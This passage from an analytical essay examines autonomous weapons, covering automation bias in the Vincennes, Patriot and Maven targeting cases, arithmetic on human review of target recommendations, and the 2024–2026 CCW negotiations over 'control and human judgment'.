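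Wood answers with a case in which the alternative to the autonomous weapon is worse. An enemy headquarters has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. A bomb would kall everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers' uniforms but sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so it would probably kill three to five of the civilians. Wood assumes that the headquarters is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. He concludes that the attacker would be legally required to use the drone instead of the bomb.

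Some people will object that the drone shoots the cleaner deliberately, while the bomb kills him as a bystander. Wood replies that the drone has no intentions, and that the attacker is aiming at the headquarters either way. His argument is strong if the bomb and the autonomous drone are the only options. If the army could also send a drone whose operator would notice the cleaner's mop, the same duty to minimise harm would count against using the autonomous one.

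### What better machines would change

The legal objection would be much weaker if the munition could recognise a bus or a surrendering crew and break off its attack. In 2015 Sparrow expected machines to have difficulty recognising surrender for perhaps several decades, though he thought they might manage to recognise the signals of tank crews. Ten years later, Wood writes that machines can reliably recognise soldiers who lay down their arms and raise their hands, and that some existing systems do so.

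Sparrow also considers a new convention that might help, in which every unit would carry an electronic beacon to signal surrender. This could work for ships, aircraft and tanks, but he thinks it is unrealistic for militias. If armies came to treat everyone without an active beacon as a target, soldiers whose beacons had broken would have no way to surrender to a machine.

More predictable machines could also narrow the responsibility gap. If the commander knows what a munition will do near a bus, she can hardly say that its behaviour was beyond her control. Another kind of improvement would be to make the machine itself responsible, but Madock finds a paradox in this. A machine that could reason morally and deserve punishment would also deserve moral consideration. Sending it into battle would be like sending a human soldier, and armies want these machines largely because they are unlike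 human soldiers. The same problem would arise for a machine that really acted for moral reasons.

No improvement in accuracy would satisfy someone who thinks a person must consider each killing. An army that accepts this objection has to let a person make each decision to kill, or use autonomous weapons only against targets with nobody inside, such as missiles.

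## How well people supervise automated weapons

Requiring a person to approve every attack protects nobody if that person always agrees with the machine. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes officials who thought they had human control because there was "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley is an engineering psychologist who has studied the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. Official inquiries into accidents give the most detailed accounts of how operators behave.

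### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying about 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. The ship's Aegis system used radars and computers to track aircraft and guide missiles, but the captain was in the loop and decided whether to fire.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's recordings with what the crew remembered. According to the recordings, the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It was inside its air corridor and sending the identification code the airport had assigned it. But the crew told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter that had left the commercial route and was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

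The F-14 label came from a military identification signal that one operator's equipment picked up once. He had left the equipment set to the range of the airfield, which the Iranian air force also used, so the signal may have come from a fighter on the ground. The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the console of the sailor who made them showed the aircraft climbing. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misperceive whatever doesn't fit. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he trusted the sailor.

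Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain knew about the aircraft for roughly the last four minutes, while he was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and he had less than a minute to make the final decision. He had held fire once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Nobody on the aircraft answered the ship's warnings, and the large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time.

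The investigating admiral concluded that the captain had made the right decision given what his crew had told him. The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. One thought it might have been "pivotal", while Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had decided the outcome. Crowe found no culpable conduct on the ship and blamed mainly Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The American military was judging itself, so the verdict deserves some suspicion, but the recordings are better evidence because they make the crew look bad.

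Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that in this case Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry does not support this, since Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft at all. But Aegis did have the correct altitude. The crew's mistake was to ignore good data under stress, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

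A similar accident happened in December 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two American fighter jets for enemy missiles in the Red Sea. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other. Both crew members of the downed jet survived. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how a lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly symbols on a supposed missile, shortly before a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy blamed poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. This time the investigators did blame the captain, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, a military news site.

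### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot accidents are closer to what critics of automation fear. Patriot can shoot down aircraft and missiles, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

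The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider airspace. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world, not on those Iraq was likely to have.

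The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After that accident, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher that became ready fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

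The pilot, Nathan White, was killed. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that his father, an Air Force veteran, said he did not hold the "young men" responsible. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The accident also shows that adding a human step is not enough, because the officer had to act before the system could fire but did not realise what his action would do.

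American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the 2003 Iraq War, and two of them were friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that earlier tests had shown that the system tended to misclassify what it tracked, but the operators' training never covered this problem.

The Defense Science Board (2005) points out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days when Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If Patriot had mistaken just one in 10,000 of those friendly flights for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. Even a crew who had heard that the system classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly would therefore have good reason to doubt each alarm.

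### What experiments have measured

Accidents do not show how often people follow bad advice from a machine. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, tried to measure this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024). Their participants were 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They were members of the public, not soldiers.

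Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to a friendly or an enemy military. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these, an "AI" or a "human analyst" then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

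People changed their answers more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested. People with almost no experience with AI tended to distrust it, people with a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had been to university and were no older than 25. The results below are for the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to answer correctly.

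| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4 to 12.1% | 15.0 to 21.3% |

The estimates account for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Across all rounds, the cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to young members of the public. The cadets' response is encouraging, because operators should trust a system more when there is evidence that it works.

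Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but they do not claim to have shown this. The two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. Cadets are also not experienced officers, and misjudging a picture put no lives at risk.

More importantly, everyone in these experiments gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. An operator of target-recommending software usually sees the recommendation first, which probably makes independent judgement harder. The experiments also tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. Everyone had at most ten seconds, so the results don't show how much better they would have done with five minutes.

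Kahn and colleagues also report that distrust was much more common than excessive trust. By their count, the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and accepted wrong advice in 3.9 per cent. The first figure seems too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice in total, close to the 516 they count. So the figure apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

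### Lavender, and the arithmetic of review

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* and the news site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the reporters that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man.

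The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the important choice was the level of confidence commanders required before accepting the system's output.

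Outsiders cannot settle this, but a low threshold and a short review would be worse together than either alone, because the low threshold would send more mistakes to reviewers and the short review would let more of them through. Reviewers approve *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrongful attacks per hour, where *N* is the number of recommendations per hour, *e* is the share that are wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch.

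Suppose that software recommends 30 targets an hour and that 10 per cent of them, or three, are wrong. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Time per target | Reviewers needed | Share of errors caught | Wrongful attacks approved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 2 minutes | 1 | 40% | 1.8 |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 80% | 0.6 |

An army with only one reviewer could still allow ten minutes per target, but it would get through just six targets an hour. It would approve a wrongful attack about once every eight hours. It would also give up four fifths of its potential attacks, so a commander in a hurry is likely to prefer the top row.

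Longer reviews help only if the reviewer can see the mistake. Suppose half of the errors come from old records, and the reviewer's screen shows those same records. A reviewer who takes ten minutes and catches 80 per cent of the other errors will still approve 1.8 wrongful attacks an hour, as many as the two-minute reviewer in the table.

According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the software's error rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent, but the two-minute reviewer relaxes and catches only 10 per cent of errors instead of 40, wrongful approvals still fall from 1.8 to 0.54 an hour. But if the army then adds equally relaxed reviewers to process 120 targets an hour, wrongful approvals rise to 2.16 an hour.

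### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States has used its Maven software to speed up targeting in much this way. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, an American corps using Maven before 2026 needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. This leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which is about 42 an hour.

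On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, at least 123 of them children.

The best-known account of the cause comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's account. The officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors, so the newsletter's headline overstates what they said. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

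Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

These accounts could all be true. If the database still listed the school as a military site, Maven could have passed the record on as its engineers intended, and a person could then have approved the strike. Petraeus's point does not settle much. We would need to know what that person saw, how long they had, whether anyone looked at a recent picture, and whether an older, slower process would have caught the error. The staff cuts are a competing explanation, since Erfan reports that they affected the office responsible for protecting civilians.

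### Drones that finish the attack alone

In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer believes the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The most common form of autonomy in Ukraine is much simpler than Maven. A pilot picks a target on a video screen, and software steers the drone for the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

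Armies want autonomous navigation because it helps drones hit their targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that it raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. But once the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, and this matters more the earlier the link fails. Little is likely to change in the last three seconds before impact, but in two minutes a civilian car could easily pull up beside the target.

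There is much less evidence of drones that choose targets by themselves, as Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U does. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, called its June 2025 study of Russian and Ukrainian drones *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate, since Ukraine benefits from alarm about Russian weapons and manufacturers in both countries want sales. Wreckage rarely shows whether a drone could choose its own targets, because that depends on its software.

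### Compared with what

A fair assessment of accidents with supervised machines must also consider how people do on their own. On the *Vincennes*, the crew got the altitude wrong even though the computer had it right. Displaying "climbing" in large letters on the captain's screen might have saved 290 lives.

Patriot also did the job it was built for, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. None of them caused damage or casualties. The Defense Science Board called this "a substantial success", but also asked for more operator control. Hawley, who has criticised the Army's use of automation since 1992, accepts that highly automated systems are necessary against a mass missile attack, because operators who insisted on checking every target would be overwhelmed. Most buildings on a target list will still be there the next day, so the same argument would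 not justify rushing through the list.

To find out whether targeting software reduces harm to civilians, one would have to compare similar units attacking similar targets under the same rules, some with the software and some without. Independent investigators would count the civilians killed. They would also have to count the strikes, in case the software makes commanders more willing to use force, as Schwarz fears.

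No army has published such a comparison. The closest is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. It covers early American use of the Maven software in Somalia, and finds that civilian harm rose after the software arrived, with no evidence that the software reduced harm. This counts against confident claims that AI makes targeting more humane. But President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, at about the time Maven began, so harm could have risen without the software.

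### Making people check

Telling operators to be vigilant does not work very well. After the Patriot shootings, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are bad at this kind of monitoring and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

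Engineers can instead build the check into the system. The software could block approval until the reviewer has opened an image of the target from the past day. In the old-records example, if this let the ten-minute reviewer catch 80 per cent of the errors caused by old records, wrongful approvals would fall from 1.8 an hour to 0.6. The software could also hide its recommendation until the reviewer has made a judgement, as in the aircraft experiments.

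Research gives some support to measures of this kind. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that designs reduce automation bias most when they make people engage with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable, because simplistic or hard-to-follow ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An operator who reads "87 per cent match: vehicle pattern, phone activity" may feel that she has checked the match when she has only read a more detailed version of the machine's output.

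Since Minab, US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the new software compares old records with fresh images, but if it draws on the same database as Maven, it may repeat Maven's mistakes instead of catching them.

Armies could also measure how often their reviewers catch errors. Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. An army could likewise add false targets to its reviewers' lists, provided it made sure that nobody could attack them. The results would replace the invented percentages in the table with real ones and show commanders at what pace the review stops being useful.

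Training can help too, but the Army's experience with Patriot suggests it has limits. The Army now teaches crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it has added scenarios like those of 2003. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when something unplanned happened that the operators had never seen before.

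## What the treaty talks have settled

For more than ten years, diplomats in Geneva have tried to turn the demand for human control into international rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. States can add protocols to it that restrict particular kinds of weapons, and it now has five, including a ban on blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 members, according to Jurist, a legal news site. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. They last adopted a protocol in 2003.

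In 2023 the members told their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements are roughly draft clauses, which states could work on without deciding whether they would end up in a binding treaty or in voluntary guidelines. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026.

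Support for turning this text into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026, more than 70 countries did, including 66 CCW members (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

### The negotiating positions

In its August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to be used only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. They could not be used against a civilian building that soldiers are using for the night, because the soldiers may have left by the time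 the weapon strikes.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could target people without a serious risk of attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects such machines to spread. Terrorists might use them, and so might police forces, even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

Both parts of this proposal would allow the warship's gun. They would also allow the loitering munition that searches for tanks, because its stored profile describes a vehicle, as long as its users respect the other limits. Its victims are still people, though, and the worry about surrendering soldiers also applies to a tank crew who have opened their hatches. The best defence of treating vehicles and people differently as targets is probably that civilians rarely travel in tanks, while a machine looking for people will regularly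 come across civilians. The proposal does not cover the recommending software, because a person decides whether to attack.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a binding treaty that covers a wide range of weapons. It asked states to combine prohibitions with positive obligations, "reject the automation of killing" and keep meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without such control, which is a brief version of the responsibility gap argument.

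Many governments favor prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. They include Austria, which wants a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", and Norway, which has called for "prohibitions and regulations". Some states worried that a broad definition would lead to a broad ban. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, many delegations answered that the definition would only determine which weapons the rules covered, and that a separate part of the text would set out which of those were prohibited.

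Russia thinks existing law is enough. Its delegate says he sees no convincing arguments for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. He thinks autonomous weapons could make the effects of war less harmful. He also calls human control important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control.

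The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, according to Jurist. In 2025 it voted against a separate UN resolution on military AI, which arranged a three-day exchange of views among governments. It said the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

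At the September meeting, China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a future mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. The United Kingdom welcomed the group's work and wanted it to continue but, unlike Austria, did not ask for treaty negotiations.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Campaigners and the ICRC still say "meaningful human control". The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) instead called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", but it lets the amount of control vary, so that a gun on the open sea might need less than a munition over a town.

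In the final week of talks, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". At least grammatically, "human" now describes only the judgement, whereas before it described the control as well.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one afternoon that week, shows how differently delegates understood the change. Greece could accept it because it thought the new text made clear that humans exercise the control. The United Kingdom liked it for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that "human mechanisms of control" are only one part of a wider set of controls, which also covers how armed forces govern their equipment.

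Israel gave the clearest explanation for supporting the reordering of the phrase "human judgment and control". It had objected to the original wording because people might take it to require ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Its delegate said that people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan a mission and decide to activate the system. This is the argument for embedded judgement, which philosophers still dispute.

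Some delegations wanted people to be able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to require constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that nobody can intervene meaningfully when an air-defence system has seconds to respond. The objection is a good one for the ship's gun but less convincing for the loitering munition, which might spend twenty minutes looking for a tank.

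The ICRC's position was closer to that of these governments than its slogan suggests. Its delegate told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. They can control its effects partly by limiting where and for how long it searches.

Delegates disagreed more sharply over whether such limits should be compulsory. The draft listed several measures for keeping a weapon under control. The ICRC's delegate said all of them were necessary, though the details would vary. Canada's delegate did not think states were obliged to take all of them and wanted states to choose according to their circumstances. Bangladesh's delegate complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "include inter alia" could make essential safeguards optional.

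Whether armies must limit their weapons' targets, area and running time seems to matter more than the order of the words. If every army had to set these limits, "control" could be vague without doing much harm. If the limits are optional, the only restriction left is the vague requirement of "control".

### What states adopted in September

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention for finishing late without missing a deadline.

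#### Which weapons it covers

The report characterises an autonomous weapon by what it "is capable of" doing. In a United Nations transcript of a session shortly before the adoption, the chair explains that this does not depend on what the system was designed for or on its primary function. States had considered proposals to use such criteria but had not adopted them. The blinding-laser protocol and Forge's classification of artefacts, by contrast, both depend on what the designer intended.

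On the chair's reading, the ship's gun is an autonomous weapon even while its crew keep it in manual mode. So is a drone that can find and attack targets without an operator, even if its maker advertises an operator for every strike.

The chair addressed attacks on a "specific group of targets" separately, saying that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the machine decides which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. The Pentagon draws a similar distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. The chair's explanation does not settle the case of a swarm that arrives after the formation has scattered.

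The report therefore defines the weapons it covers by a single threshold rather than a scale of autonomy like Sharkey's. It does not prohibit weapons just for crossing that threshold, and a weapon with the human out of the loop is acceptable if its users can comply with the law. How much control a user needs then depends on the target and the surroundings.

#### What it prohibits and requires

The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It also prohibited using a weapon when its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States were not to make or buy weapons that could not comply, though they could keep a few for training and developing countermeasures. Human Rights Watch confirms that the adopted report restricts weapons that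 cannot comply with the law.

These rules add little, because it is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL. The condition about effects is the most useful because it applies a general principle to the typical problem with these weapons. A commander who has no idea what her munition will do over a crowded town cannot lawfully launch it there. The July draft omitted the ICRC's two additional rules, and the ICRC warned that without them the text might merely restate existing law.

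Several other provisions changed between the drafts and the adopted report.

| | In the drafts | In the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and measures into account at these stages | No reference, according to Human Rights Watch |
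| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | All four in the July 2026 draft | No reference, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Legal review of new weapons | States "should" do it | States "must" do it, judging by Turkey's statement on the last evening |

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

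This leaves fewer requirements at the design stage than many states wanted. A munition that recognised enemy tanks by the background might pass every test, then fail in a place with different scenery. A duty to make its workings explainable would have given the engineers a reason to find out which features it relied on. The July draft would also have required its identification of targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

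The report still partly covers the design stage. According to the chair's summary for the September preparatory meeting, it contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army could hardly meet that requirement without testing the munition. But the scenery problem will be more expensive to fix if the engineers learn about it only from the tests.

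Engineers can still consider ethics after its removal from the text, and the Martens Clause still applies because it is already part of the law. But a diplomat who argues that a lawful design is wrong can no longer cite the text for support.

At the use stage, the report requires control and human judgement and specifies how people are to exercise them. The December draft gives an idea of the measures that states had in mind:

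- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through learning while it operates
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself.

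The third measure would rule out a munition that learned in flight to attack lorries as well as tanks. The last measure gives armies a lot of discretion, since a munition without a radio link could satisfy it by shutting itself down after twenty minutes.

By the final week, the chair's proposal no longer limited the number of attacks, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to restore the limit. Limits on time and area don't make it redundant, though other delegates could reasonably have thought they did. If an army releases 50 munitions over five square kilometres for ten minutes, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, even though the area is small and the time is short.

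#### What it leaves to states

Neither the December draft nor the measures under discussion in the final week set a maximum area or duration. The ICRC's delegate cited this as evidence that the measures were already flexible enough. An army whose weapons search a patch of desert for ten minutes and one whose weapons search a province for a day could both say that they have limited them. Such a claim would be harder to check than compliance with the 400-gram limit on exploding bullets.

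States also disagree about which law human control has to serve. Human Rights Watch says the report narrowed this from all international law to IHL. The chair's summary uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which might include a little more than IHL. Panama's delegate had argued that human rights law also applies in war. In a UN General Assembly resolution from the previous December, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. The difference would matter most to people living under occupation, where soldiers often act as police.

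### The same words, read differently

Turkey showed how little a state had to concede to join the consensus. In a statement for the record on the last evening, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. Turkey understood "must" in the text to repeat duties that each state already had. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons, so on its reading even "must" may not require anything new of it. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

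The Netherlands' foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In the CCW, consensus means that no state objected. This is much weaker than agreement on what the text means, a distinction reflected in the subtitle ("Consensus Without Agreement?") of EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

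An army might launch a loitering munition over a town for an hour without a radio link, after engineers had tested it carefully and an officer had judged that the operation would be lawful. This might be enough under Israel's account of human judgement. Bangladesh wanted judgement to "remain meaningful in relation to the circumstances in which force is applied", and an officer who cannot see the town for an hour would struggle to meet that standard. Both governments could cite the phrase "control and human judgment" to support their positions.

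This vagueness made the report possible. Israel and Turkey would not have supported a requirement for constant control, and Singapore raised a sensible objection to it that applies to every country with air defences. Austria and Panama would presumably not have supported a statement that a lawful decision at launch is always enough. The vague wording still commits governments to something. Russia now says publicly that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, and it would be awkward for any member to claim that a weapon needs no human judgement.

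But critics will struggle to show that anyone has broken such a rule, and no court is in place to clarify what it means. If each state may choose its own form of control, as Russia wants, a government accused of launching an uncontrolled weapon can reply that the weapon was under the form of control it had chosen. The agreement is probably best seen as a list of topics for a future treaty, with some of the most demanding ones removed.

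### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". Austria's delegate answered that another mandate to deliberate would resolve nothing.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol to follow that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Løvold, who writes a disarmament newsletter, openly favours a treaty. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end.

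On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

The 163 votes cannot all be counted as support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Some of the countries that voted are also not members of the CCW. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, including some that were undecided. On any of these counts, supporters greatly outnumber the five opponents, but under the consensus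 rule a single opponent can block a decision.

Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's opening day, Monday 16 November. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the closed-door talks on the proposal.

| When | What the proposal said |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
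| Thursday evening | The same, but with the main terms in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

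The last change was for Russia, which reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". According to rumors among delegates, its team had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

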